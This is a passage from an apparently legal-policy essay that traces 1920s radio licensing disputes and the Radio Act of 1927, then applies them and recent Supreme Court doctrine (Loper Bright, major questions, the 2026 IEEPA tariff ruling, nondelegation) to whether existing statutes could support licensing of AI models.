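Wilkerson did not mention Intercity, in which Van Orsdel had let the Secretary select a station's wavelength. Davis called Wilkerson's conclusion "diametrically opposed" to that decision.

Hoover could have complied with both rulings by licensing every qualified applicant, choosing a wavelength for each, and not prosecuting under section 1 the stations that departed from the terms of their licenses. Intercity was a civil case about whether he had to issue a license, and Van Orsdel's opinion discussed choosing a wavelength but not hours. Zenith was a criminal case about a station that broke the terms of its license, and Wilkerson asked whether section 1 made it a crime to operate, on any wavelength, outside the licensed hours.

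The reasoning of the two rulings is harder to reconcile, because wavelengths and hours appear in the same clause of section 2. Van Orsdel assumed that the duty to state a wavelength included the power to select it, while Wilkerson assumed that the duty to state the hours only required the Secretary to copy what Congress had decided. These are the two readings Davis described, and it would be odd for both to apply to the same clause.

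A court might be able to accept both Van Orsdel's view of wavelengths and Wilkerson's view of hours without contradicting itself, because Section 2 referred to wavelengths authorized "for the prevention of interference" but attached no purpose to the hours. Preventing interference is a usable standard for choosing a wavelength, since an engineer can estimate which of the available ones would cause the least. It gives little guidance for dividing time, as the split between WJAZ and KOA shows. However, neither judge drew this distinction, and Wilkerson's general statement that the Secretary could add no regulations leaves little room for it.

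Even this would not completely remove the conflict, because Zenith had used the wrong wavelength as well as the wrong hours. Van Orsdel had written that the wavelength named in a license "merely measures the extent of the privilege granted". If so, a station on another wavelength was operating outside its privilege, much as if it had no license, and would seem to have violated section 1. Wilkerson held that Zenith had not. Van Orsdel's words fit the government's case in Zenith better than Wilkerson's answer, although Van Orsdel was not thinking about punishment when he wrote them.

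In the Missouri case, *Carmichael v. Anderson*, decided later in 1926, the Secretary had required two stations on the same wavelength to agree on a timetable before he would license one of them. According to Davis, the court said that the Secretary might have no power to impose restrictions beyond those in the Act, but could "undoubtedly" include restrictions that the parties had agreed to. That distinction would have mattered to Zenith, since McDonald had proposed the Thursday hours.

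Davis doubted that the court was right, because an official's authority comes from Congress and private companies cannot enlarge it by consenting. His objection is convincing when applied to punishment. Two stations might be able to hold each other to a timetable by contract, but their agreement could not make breaking the timetable a federal crime.

Together, the rulings left Hoover with very little control over the number of stations or their behavior. Under Intercity he had to license every qualified applicant, although White says Hoover had stopped issuing broadcasting licenses in October 1925 because the band was full. Under Zenith he could not use section 1 against a licensed station that ignored its hours. He could perhaps have revoked the license of a station that repeatedly broke Congress's regulations, but the Act did not specify whether he would then have to give its owner a new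 one on request. Neither court had authority over the other, so Hoover asked the Attorney General what powers he still had.

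## How Congress answered the rulings, and what authority they carry now

William Donovan, the acting Attorney General, answered Hoover on July 8, 1926. According to Davis, Donovan mentioned the court decisions without discussing them and virtually adopted Wilkerson's conclusions. He reasoned that Congress had written the regulations it wanted into the 1912 Act and had given nobody the power to add to them. Broadcasters still needed licenses, but Donovan found no authority for most of the conditions Hoover had been putting in them.

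On wavelengths, Donovan relied on the first two of Congress's nineteen regulations. The first had each station designate its own normal wavelength outside the government band, and the second let it use others as well. He called this a "direct legislative regulation of the use of wavelengths", which left no room for the Secretary to assign channels. Van Orsdel had taken the opposite view in Intercity. Donovan's reading fits the text better, because the regulations have the station designate its wavelength. It can also account for the phrase "for the prevention of interference" in section 2, because giving each class of station its own wavelengths prevented interference between classes.

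Donovan also found no general authority to fix a broadcaster's hours, which was the main issue in Zenith, or to limit its transmitter power. Congress had already dealt with power in its own regulations.

Finally, he advised that the Act did not authorize licenses of limited duration, a question neither court had ruled on. Broadcasting licenses came up for renewal every 90 days. If they lasted until revoked for cause instead, Hoover would lose the regular chance to refuse renewal.

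Hoover could still have cited Intercity in court to support his power over wavelengths. But he depended on the Justice Department to prosecute stations and to defend him when they sued, so he could hardly keep assigning wavelengths when it thought he had no power to do so. His department stopped assigning them, and its licenses now only stated the wavelength the applicant had picked. This gave stations more freedom than Wilkerson's ruling had, since he thought the fifteenth regulation still barred WJAZ from changing wavelength.

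### The disorder of 1926

Davis counts 528 broadcasting stations on July 1, 1926, and says there was little interference. For January 1, 1927, he gives 611 stations in one passage and 671 in another. A December 1926 magazine article, quoted by Hazlett (1990) in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, reported about 75 new stations since July and about as many that had changed wavelengths. Davis's figure of 611, an increase of 83, fits that report better.

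If only about 75 stations changed wavelengths, most must have kept theirs. But a few could still cause a lot of interference, as Wilkerson (1929) explained in a later radio case, *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co*. A 5,000-watt station like WJAZ could at times spoil its channel for every other station in the country. He wrote that adding one station to a channel cleared for high-powered broadcasting would cut the area the channel served from about 500,000 square miles to 17,000 or 18,000.

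Radio regulation broke down after Donovan's opinion, when the department stopped assigning wavelengths and began licensing new stations again. The rulings had already made the department's position doubtful, but stations had mostly kept to their assignments until then. Wilkerson decided Zenith in April 1926, and Davis reports little interference at the start of July. President Coolidge told Congress that December that the department's authority had broken down "due to the decisions of the courts", which does not quite fit this timing.

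Hazlett argues that Hoover let the disorder grow because he had wanted a new statute for years and knew the disorder would push Congress to pass one. He had held a radio conference every year from 1922 to 1925 but held none in 1926, when the industry most needed one. By one account from that October, nearly all the broadcasters urged him to regulate by common consent, and he refused. A senator remarked that this "seemed almost like an invitation to the broadcasters to do their worst". Officials in the department's radio division had reportedly welcomed the Zenith decision because it would force Congress to act.

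Hazlett also faults Hoover for not appealing Zenith. This is weaker evidence against him, because the government generally cannot appeal an acquittal. Hoover would probably have needed a new case in another court. His decision not to call a conference is harder to explain, since he needed no statutory power to invite broadcasters to a meeting. It shows that he did less than he could have, but not why. He may have thought a voluntary plan would fail once any station could ignore it without penalty.

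### Whether the courts were solving the problem

Hazlett argues more broadly that state courts had begun to control interference by protecting stations' claims to their wavelengths, and that Congress acted partly to stop the courts. These claims had become valuable. When AT&T sold its New York station WEAF to the Radio Corporation of America for $1 million in 1926, the parties attributed $800,000 of the price to its channel.

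The main example is *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*. The *Chicago Daily Tribune* owned WGN, which broadcast on 990 kilohertz. In September 1926 another Chicago station moved close to that frequency, and the *Tribune* sued in an Illinois court. The rival argued that 40 kilohertz was enough separation and that listeners' poor receivers caused any remaining interference. On November 17 Judge Francis Wilson refused to lift a temporary injunction against the rival and ordered it to stay at least 50 kilohertz from WGN until the final hearing.

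Wilson compared a station's wavelength to a trade name, which can become a company's property once the public associates it with the company's goods. WGN had spent money teaching listeners where to find it, and he thought that using the wavelength first gave it the better right. He could reach this result only because he concluded that Congress had not taken over the field from the states. He relied on Donovan's opinion, agreeing that nothing in the 1912 Act prevented the rival from using the frequency.

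By February 1927 Radio Broadcast was reporting that various courts had upheld priority in wavelengths or were about to. But Wilson's ruling was a preliminary decision by one trial judge in one county, as Hazlett acknowledges, and a signal that crossed state borders would have raised hard questions about which state's law applied.

Some members of Congress worried about decisions like Wilson's. Representative Wallace White of Maine, who wrote the House's radio bill, said that without legislation the courts would inevitably find that the first user of a wavelength had the better right to it, "as they have determined". But in the same passage he said that interference was compelling the effort to legislate. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the rival Senate bill, was less concerned about interference. He expected business to end the chaos, and wanted the government to keep "complete and absolute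 control of the right to use the air".

The court decisions and the interference probably explain the timing of Congress's action better than the content of the law it passed. Since 1923, three bills for discretionary licensing had passed one house and then failed. In May 1926, six months before the Oak Leaves decision, a Senate committee reported that choosing among stations required "a high order of discretion".

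### What Congress enacted

Congress first passed a stopgap joint resolution, approved on December 8, 1926, three weeks after Wilson's decision. It limited broadcasting licenses to 90 days and others to two years, according to the text in the U.S. Code. Applicants had to sign a waiver of any claim to a wavelength before getting a license. The resolution reversed Donovan's advice on license duration and blocked the kind of right Wilson had recognized, but it did not let Hoover refuse a license or assign a channel.

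The U.S. Congress granted those powers on February 23, 1927, in the *United States Radio Act of 1927* (1927). The law repealed the 1912 Act and ended every existing license. It gave the licensing powers to a new Federal Radio Commission of five members, one from each of five regions. The commission formally organized on March 15, according to its *Annual Report* (1927). Most of its powers were to pass to the Secretary of Commerce after a year, but Congress kept extending the arrangement. In 1934, Congress replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), under a very similar statute.

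The Act supplied each of the four licensing powers expressly.

| Power | Under the 1912 Act, after Donovan's opinion | Under the Radio Act of 1927 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a license | Yes | Yes (section 1) |
| Refuse one | Not to a qualified applicant | Yes, if granting it would not serve "public interest, convenience, or necessity" (sections 9 and 11) |
| Attach conditions | Almost none beyond Congress's own regulations | Yes, including wavelength, power and hours for each station (section 4) |
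| Punish a breach or revoke | For breaking Congress's rules; "cause" for revocation undefined | Yes, including for breaking the commission's conditions (sections 14 and 32) |

Section 9 created a screening license. It said the commission "shall grant" a license to any applicant "if public convenience, interest, or necessity will be served thereby", which left the commission to judge whether a station would serve the public. If the commission was not satisfied with an application, it had to offer the applicant a hearing. An applicant it turned down could appeal to the court that had decided Intercity, and that court could "alter or revise" the decision, whereas the Intercity company had only been able to ask for a mandamus.

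Congress also required the commission to refuse some applicants, including any company in which foreigners could vote more than one-fifth of the stock. If German investors did control the Sayville company through their shares, this rule would have barred the license that the Secretary had to grant it in 1912.

Section 4 addressed most of Donovan's objections by requiring the commission to assign frequencies "for each individual station" and to determine each station's power and hours. Section 9 limited licenses to three years for broadcasters and five for others. The new law also gave licensees a protection that Zenith had lacked. The commission could not change a station's wavelength or hours without the licensee's consent unless it judged that the change would serve the public or bring about fuller compliance with the Act.

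Section 32 set a fine of up to $500 for each violation of any "restriction, or condition made or imposed by the licensing authority", so prosecutors no longer had to argue that a departure from the license violated section 1. That wording clearly covers what Zenith did. The commission could also revoke a license for "failure to operate substantially as set forth in the license", after 30 days' notice and, if the station asked, a hearing.

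The drafting left a possible overlap in penalties, of the kind that had helped Zenith. Section 1 still forbade transmitting except in accordance with a license, and section 33 punished a violation of "any provision of this Act" with a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both. A station that broadcast at the wrong hour might therefore have faced either that penalty or the smaller fine in section 32. Wilkerson's preference for the specific, smaller penalty would favor section 32, but prosecutors could have answered that Congress had made that fine an addition to "any other penalties provided by law".

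### How the courts received the standard

Congress did not define "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The phrase came from public utility law, and Congress had used a similar one in 1920 for new railroad lines. Readers of Wilkerson's remarks on delegation in Zenith might have expected a challenge to the undefined standard.

Wilkerson himself heard the challenge. In 1928 the commission refused to renew the license of a 5,000-watt station in Homewood, Illinois. The owners threatened to broadcast anyway, and the government asked for an injunction. The owners argued that the standard left the decision to the commission's whim and so delegated legislative power to it. Wilkerson rejected the argument and issued the injunction in 1929.

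He read the standard together with the rest of the Act, which required the commission to prevent interference, establish good service and, after a 1928 amendment, treat the five regions equally. He added that even an invalid refusal would have left the station without a license, so it had to appeal rather than go on the air anyway. The case suggests that the Zenith ruling resulted from the poor wording of the 1912 Act rather than hostility to licensing. The comparison is imperfect because in 1929 the government sought an injunction, not a conviction as in Zenith.

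Wilkerson also addressed the property claims that had worried Congress. He held that nobody could have a right to a frequency against the government's legitimate use of its regulatory power, and that the waiver that applicants had to sign added nothing to that power.

The Supreme Court took up the standard in *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Bros.* (1933). The commission had given a frequency shared by two Illinois stations to a station in Gary, Indiana, because Illinois had more than its quota of radio service and Indiana had less. The Illinois stations dated from 1924 and 1925 and the Gary station from 1927, so a first-come, first-served rule would have protected the Illinois stations. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (1932) sided with the Illinois stations, finding no evidence that conditions had materially changed since the commission's 1928 reallocation. The Supreme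 Court restored the commission's decision. It held that the standard did not confer unlimited power, because its meaning came from the rest of the Act, the nature of radio and the quality of the service at stake.

*NBC v. United States* (1943) tested the "public interest" standard on an issue less closely related to radio interference. The FCC had announced that it would refuse licenses to stations that engaged in certain practices with the national networks. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the standard was not so vague that it made the delegation to the FCC unconstitutional.

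NBC also limits one of the arguments that helped Intercity. The 1912 Act specifically barred some applicants, which suggests that Hoover could not turn away others. Congress had similarly listed antitrust convictions as a ground for the FCC to withhold a license, but the Court refused to infer that the commission had to ignore anticompetitive conduct when there had been no conviction. The two cases are consistent, because the FCC had a general power to refuse licenses in the public interest and Hoover had none. A list of specific grounds is good evidence against a general power only if the statute does not grant that power elsewhere.

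### What the rulings are worth as precedent

Neither ruling binds a court deciding whether an existing statute authorizes an AI license. A single trial judge decided Zenith, so other judges may find it persuasive but need not follow it. Intercity carries more weight because it comes from the court that became the D.C. Circuit, which hears many of the challenges to federal agencies. But the court interpreted only the 1912 Act, which Congress repealed in 1927. The Supreme Court never reviewed either decision, and the two conflict on whether the Secretary could choose a wavelength.

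Later courts have cited the two rulings mainly as history. In American Bond, Wilkerson gave them one sentence, explaining that courts had found that the 1912 Act limited the government's authority to deal with interference. The U.S. Supreme Court cited both in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), when it upheld rules giving people a chance to reply to attacks made on the air. The judges in Brandywine later repeated the summary of Intercity from a note in that opinion. The Court also wrote that before 1927 the allocation of frequencies "was left entirely to the private sector, and the result was chaos". This is wrong about most of the period, since Hoover's department had assigned wavelengths until July 1926.

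*Jordan v. Department of Justice*, a 1978 freedom-of-information case, may have cited Intercity for its reasoning. The footnote citing it comes just before one on the proper function of legislative history, so the judges were probably interested in how Van Orsdel had used the committee report.

The rulings are more useful today as examples of how to read a licensing statute. Both judges looked for words that granted the particular power in dispute. They did not assume that a power to require licenses included other licensing powers, or accept the department's practice as a substitute for statutory language. Wilkerson also required clear words before convicting anyone, which remains ordinary criminal law. None of these principles was new in the 1920s, however, and a court today could cite more recent authority for all of them.

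A company challenging an AI license might get more help from the Radio Act of 1927 than from either ruling. The Act shows the wording Congress used when it wanted officials to be able to refuse a license and enforce its terms, and the company's lawyers could compare that wording with whatever older statute the government relied on.

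## How courts now decide whether a statute grants a claimed power

A judge hearing a challenge to an AI license today would begin with the words of the statute, as Van Orsdel and Wilkerson did. But since the 1980s, the U.S. Supreme Court has twice changed how much weight judges give to the government's reading of those words. It has also developed a separate rule for claims to very large powers. The most useful recent decision for AI is a tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The Court rejected the President's reading of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets him restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency, including through licenses.

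### Who decides what an unclear statute means

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court that found a statute unclear had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it. Hoover might have won under that rule, because his argument from the Act's clause on wavelengths was at least reasonable.

The Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring-fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers the government required on their boats, and the lower courts had deferred to the agency. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the APA requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves. When a statute is unclear, a judge must now find its best reading and cannot adopt the agency's reading merely because it is possible.

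Judges may still respect the government's reading of a statute, especially if officials adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and have kept to it since. Congress can also still grant discretion, for example by telling an agency to set "reasonable" or "appropriate" terms. The agency then makes the choice, and the court decides how far the discretion extends and whether the agency gave sensible reasons.

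Van Orsdel divided the Intercity case in much this way. He decided for himself whether Hoover could refuse a license but left the choice of wavelength to Hoover. A court would probably divide an AI case at a similar point. If Congress asked the Secretary of Commerce to judge a model's risks, the court would leave most of that judgment to him. But if he relied on an older law that does not mention AI, the court would decide for itself whether that law covered AI models.

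### Claims to very large powers

Even when a statute's broad words seem to cover what the government has done, the government can lose under the major questions doctrine. This doctrine requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic or political importance to show clear authorization from Congress. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* that the concern is more likely to arise when an agency finds a new and transformative power in an old statute.

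In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency argued that its authority to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants included shifting electricity generation away from coal across the country. The Court held, 6 to 3, that Congress had not clearly given the agency that power. The agency had never claimed such broad power under the provision, Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program, and compliance would have cost billions of dollars. Still, the agency's reading was not strained, since closing coal plants does reduce emissions, as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in the tariff case.

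*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned a law that let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student aid rules during a national emergency. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, the Secretary invoked this power to cancel about $430 billion of loans. The government argued that Congress writes emergency laws broadly on purpose, but the Court ruled against it.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case but supports the doctrine in general, drew four considerations from earlier decisions: whether the government has found a new power in an old, generally worded statute, how it read the statute in the past, whether the power suits the agency's expertise, and whether the statutory language is obscure or incidental. Gorsuch accepted roughly the same list but did not treat it as complete. He noted that the government can do well on one of the four and still lose.

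A statute can authorize a measure without naming it. On the same day in January 2022, the Court blocked one federal vaccine requirement and allowed another, both issued under statutes that did not mention vaccines. The blocked requirement covered 84 million workers, and a workplace-safety agency had based it on its power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions". The requirement the Court allowed covered health-care workers and rested on a general power to set safety requirements for health facilities. Vaccinating medical staff was a familiar precaution, but the workplace agency had never adopted a broad public health rule in its roughly fifty years of existence.

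A license to train frontier models, if based on, say, an old consumer-safety statute, would look more like the workplace rule. Nobody would have read the statute that way before, its language would probably be general, and the agency might know little about AI. If Congress had also considered AI licensing bills and declined to pass them, a challenger could cite that against the license, as opponents of the coal rule did.

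### The tariff ruling

In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and responded to both with tariffs. He set rates of at least 10 percent on goods from nearly every trading partner and, for a time, 145 percent on most Chinese goods. The government conceded that the President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so he depended entirely on a statute, as Hoover had.

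After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the President may use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to "regulate" or "prohibit" the "importation or exportation" of property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that this language does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined the part that interprets the text.

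Roberts reasoned that to regulate something ordinarily means to control it by rules, not to tax it. The government could not find any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. It agreed that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. IEEPA's power to regulate also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. When Congress has let Presidents set tariffs, it has used words like "duty" and imposed limits, such as a maximum of 15 percent for 150 days.

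Justice Elena Kagan made the point about context by counting the actions IEEPA authorizes. Its nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and eleven objects, such as "importation" and "transfer", combine to make 99 possible actions. If "regulate importation" included tariffs, it would be the only one of the 99 that raised revenue.

Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, relied heavily on history. In 1971 President Nixon imposed a 10 percent tariff on most imports, and an appeals court upheld it under an earlier law containing the same phrase. In 1976 the Supreme Court unanimously let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a power to "adjust" imports. Congress passed IEEPA the next year, and Kavanaugh thought its members would have expected the phrase to cover tariffs. He also found it odd that the President could block every import from China but could not charge a tariff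 of one dollar.

The majority answered that one ruling by a specialized appeals court had not settled the phrase's meaning. It considered the oil statute broader because that law let the President take whatever action he "deems necessary" and mentioned duties nearby. It also said that tariffs were not a milder form of prohibition, because they raise money.

The dissent's history shows that a member of Congress in 1977 could reasonably have expected IEEPA to allow some tariffs, but it is less convincing evidence that Congress meant to allow unlimited ones. Kavanaugh explained the missing limits by saying that a President needs flexibility in an emergency. That would be a good reason to drop slow procedures, but a weaker reason to drop every cap on tariff rates.

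### What the justices said about licenses

The ruling leaves IEEPA's licensing power mostly untouched. The statute allows the President to act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". Roberts quoted the phrase but did not interpret it, and he declined to define the full extent of the power to regulate imports.

Only Kavanaugh argued from the phrase "or otherwise," which he took as a sign that Congress had not restricted the President to particular means. He added in a footnote that a business may have to pay a fee for its license, and that this fee can be equivalent to a tariff. The majority did not answer the footnote, but under its reasoning IEEPA probably does not authorize a license fee designed to raise revenue, because such a fee would be a tax.

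An ordinary license, which permits a transaction the President has otherwise forbidden, has a much firmer basis. IEEPA gives the President the power to prohibit, which the 1912 Act did not give the Secretary. If the President may forbid an export, he can presumably decline to license it. IEEPA also lets him act "under such regulations as he may prescribe", the kind of express rule-making power that Wilkerson could not find in the 1912 Act.

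The conditions the President may attach to a license are less certain. Kagan thought that quotas and quarantines fitted IEEPA well because they restrict what comes into the country. By analogy, the President could probably let a company export a model only to certain customers, or only with certain safeguards. A condition on how the company trains models for domestic use would be harder to defend, because it would control something other than the foreign transaction. The government would reply that the power to refuse a license includes the lesser power to grant one with conditions. The Court rejected a similar argument about tariffs, but only because it considered tariffs different in kind from restrictions, and most license conditions are restrictions.

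Gorsuch discussed an older licensing dispute that would help a company in Intercity's position. The town of Cahaba, Alabama, had authority to license liquor sellers, and it charged $1,000 for a license. In 1857 an Alabama court held that this price was effectively a ban, which the town could not impose without an express grant of power. An AI company could cite the case against an agency that had a power to license but no stated power to refuse a license. The case would be of little use against a President acting under IEEPA, because that statute includes the word "prohibit".

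### Emergencies and foreign affairs

Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, and Roberts answered that the Court had rejected the same argument in the student loan case. He noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, including the first, which began with the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. Emergency powers can evidently last for decades, so it is risky to read them more generously than other powers.

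The justices were more deeply divided over foreign affairs. Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had never applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. He argued that the doctrine depends partly on what Congress likely intended, and that Congress usually intends to give the President wide discretion in foreign affairs. He counted tariffs as foreign affairs because Presidents use them to bargain with other governments, even though they have large effects at home.

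Roberts reasoned that the Constitution assigns the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, so he would not expect Congress to give it up in vague language. He left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign relations.

Gorsuch thought the major questions doctrine does not apply when the President uses only his own constitutional powers, and that it may have less force when his powers overlap with those of Congress. But he objected that Kavanaugh's exception had no clear limit. The Court had applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA*, even though that case was about climate change, a global problem.

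Gorsuch's objection matters for AI because officials can describe almost any AI rule as part of a competition with China or a defense against foreign attacks. Kavanaugh's exception is probably not quite wide enough to cover all such rules, because he stressed that IEEPA expressly concerns foreign affairs and that the tariffs did not apply to goods produced in America. A license to export a model would fit his exception much better than a license to train one for domestic use.

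### Why the split matters for AI

| Justices | Does IEEPA authorize tariffs? | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Applied it |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Considered it unnecessary |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Considered the statute clear enough, and the doctrine inapplicable to foreign affairs |

The Congressional Research Service explains that only the parts of Roberts's opinion that a majority joined are binding precedent. Those parts interpret IEEPA's text. Lower courts must still apply the major questions doctrine as the Court stated it in the coal and student loan cases, but no majority has decided whether the doctrine extends to foreign affairs.

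If the government based an AI license on a purely domestic statute, a challenger could expect six of the nine justices to take the doctrine seriously. Kavanaugh called himself a strong proponent of it, and Thomas and Alito have joined earlier decisions that applied it. If the license were based on an export or emergency statute, those three would probably refuse to apply the doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson do not rely on it for either kind of statute. The challenger would then have at most three votes for the doctrine, and so would need to win on the statute's text.

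The tariff case shows that this is possible, since the three justices in Kagan's group needed nothing else. Kavanaugh claimed that only those three thought the ordinary meaning of the phrase excluded tariffs, but he seems to have undercounted. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also wrote that the most natural reading of IEEPA did not include tariffs.

But a challenger could not count on Kagan's group in every case. Gorsuch complained that Kagan and Sotomayor had read broad language generously in earlier cases, such as those on coal and student loans. Kagan replied that her method does not always favor or disfavor the government, because Congress writes different kinds of statutes. If the ordinary meaning of an export statute covered AI models, her group and Kavanaugh's could together rule for the government without requiring it to show clear authorization.

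Barrett and Gorsuch also differ over what the doctrine requires. Barrett treats it as part of ordinary reading, in which a sensible reader expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself, so less obvious clues can be enough to show that Congress granted a power. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress, and would require a clear statement even if the government's reading were otherwise the better one. A long, well-known history of licensing under a broadly worded statute might satisfy Barrett but not Gorsuch.

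### How the radio arguments would fare today

Hoover would probably lose both cases again, though some of the arguments against him have become stronger and others weaker.

The Attorney General's 1912 opinion would help Intercity even more today, because judges may still respect early official interpretations of this kind after Loper Bright. It is also relevant to Kavanaugh's second consideration. In a 2000 tobacco case, for example, the Court ruled against the Food and Drug Administration partly because the agency had long denied having authority over cigarettes.

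Kagan's argument about tariffs is a close modern counterpart to Wilkerson's argument about the smaller penalty. She doubted that Congress would have written careful limits into its tariff laws if a President could avoid them all by declaring an emergency. An AI company could make the same argument if the government used a general statute to avoid the limits of a more specific one.

In the tariff case, most justices gave little weight to committee reports of the kind Van Orsdel quoted. The exception was Jackson, who considers such reports among the best evidence of what Congress wanted. Kagan used the reports on IEEPA only as additional support, in a footnote that Sotomayor and Jackson joined. Roberts did not use them to interpret the statute, and Kavanaugh cited one only to show that members of Congress knew about the Nixon tariffs.

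Wilkerson's argument, which relied on doubt about the statute's meaning, would still help a criminal defendant. A company bringing a civil suit generally could not win just by showing that the statute was unclear, because the judge would have to find its best reading. But if the government claimed a major power, the major questions doctrine would give the company a similar advantage without anyone having to risk prosecution.

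Gorsuch argued that the demand for clear authority is much older than its name. In *United States v. Eaton* (1892), for instance, the Court required distinct authority before a breach of regulations could be punished as a crime. Wilkerson reasoned similarly in Zenith. Barrett replied that judges in the older federal cases were trying to work out what the legislature meant, not requiring it to speak more clearly than usual. Her description fits Intercity well, because Van Orsdel relied on the Act and its history and did not ask whether the power to refuse a radio license was unusually important.

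### Whether the doctrine reaches export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main statute behind ordinary export licensing, so the scope of the major questions doctrine could affect the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, argues that controls on civilian technology may be open to challenge under the doctrine. Following Gorsuch, he asks what authority the President would have if the statute did not cover his action. The answer was none for tariffs, and Del Terzo thinks it is the same for ordinary commercial exports, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce.

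Del Terzo's main example is the Biden administration's restrictions on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, which began in October 2022. They affected hundreds of billions of dollars of trade and had no precedent on that scale. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) allows controls for foreign policy reasons, and Del Terzo considers this power close to the open-ended authority that the Court found inadequate for tariffs.

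He also gives the government's best replies. Officials ran export controls under IEEPA for 17 years after an earlier export law expired in 2001, until Congress replaced that arrangement with more specific authority in ECRA. For technology with clear military uses, the President could also cite his role as commander in chief. Many AI models have both civilian and military uses, so the government would have a reasonable chance of applying this second argument to them.

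Del Terzo's prediction depends on Gorsuch's concurrence, which no other justice joined. Gorsuch gave foreign commerce as an example of a field where the powers of Congress and the President can overlap, because the President negotiates treaties. But in a footnote he quoted a scholar who denied that the President has any independent power to regulate foreign commerce directly. His vote in an export case is therefore hard to predict.

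IEEPA never mentions tariffs, but an export control statute plainly authorizes restrictions on exports. A challenger to export controls would more likely have to argue about the limits of that power, such as what counts as an export or how far a condition may regulate a company's domestic business.

The law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith doubt that the doctrine restrains economic security powers much. In a 2024 article, which Kavanaugh quoted at length, they argued that it probably has less force in foreign affairs, where Congress has good reason to write broad laws. They noted that Presidents have used IEEPA and its predecessor for about a century and imposed trade-related sanctions under broadly worded laws since the founding.

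Gorsuch cited the same article against the government, for Bradley and Goldsmith's statement that IEEPA is not obviously connected to any independent presidential power. Their case for leniency toward the government therefore rests mainly on what Congress probably intended and on long practice. Practice is good evidence for familiar measures, such as stopping shipments of sensitive goods to a hostile country, but weaker evidence for a new kind of control. The government would have to show that restricting access to an AI model is the same sort of measure as the familiar ones.

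A company can also defeat a national security measure without relying on the doctrine, if the statute contains a suitable exception. The first Trump administration tried to ban the video app TikTok under IEEPA. As Del Terzo recounts, federal courts blocked the ban because Congress had barred the President from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", even indirectly. In 2024 Congress passed a statute aimed at apps controlled by foreign adversaries, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

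## Limits on what Congress may delegate, and on licensing speech

Congress could avoid most arguments about old statutes by passing a new one that plainly let an official refuse AI licenses. But the Constitution would still require Congress to give the official some standard to follow. If the license covered speech, the First Amendment would require a more exact standard and a fair procedure.

Wilkerson touched on the first of these limits in Zenith, when he asked what "test or standard" Congress had set for the Secretary's discretion over broadcasting hours. Two years later, in *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court announced the test that courts still use. Congress had put a duty of four cents a pound on the chemical barium dioxide and let the President change it by up to half to equalize production costs in the United States and abroad. Chief Justice Taft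 upheld the arrangement because Congress had given the President an "intelligible principle" to follow.

The Court has since accepted much looser instructions. An agency may set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", or regulate broadcasting in the "public interest", as in NBC. Only two federal statutes have failed the test, both in 1935. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had let the President ban shipments of certain petroleum products without saying when or why he should. In *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, it had let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, with little guidance beyond the aim of reviving the economy. The *Harvard Law Review*'s case note *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

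Wilkerson's constitutional doubt would therefore carry less weight today, because preventing interference is a clearer goal than many that the Court has approved.

### The 2025 decision on delegation

The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress requires telephone companies to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the FCC sets the share of certain revenues that the companies must pay. A nonprofit called Consumers' Research sued over the share for early 2022, which was 25.2 percent, arguing that the payments were taxes and that Congress had to fix the rate or cap the total.

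The Court disagreed, 6 to 3. Justice Kagan asked whether Congress had made clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. She saw no reason the boundary had to be a number, since Congress could satisfy the challengers' rule by letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, a cap too high to limit the agency.

The wording of a statute could limit the FCC better than a numerical cap. Congress had told the FCC to raise "sufficient" funds, which Kagan read as a maximum as well as a minimum. Someone who is asked for sufficient food for five people and orders 500 pizzas has not followed instructions. Congress had also specified whom to help and limited the basic program to essential, affordable and widely used services.

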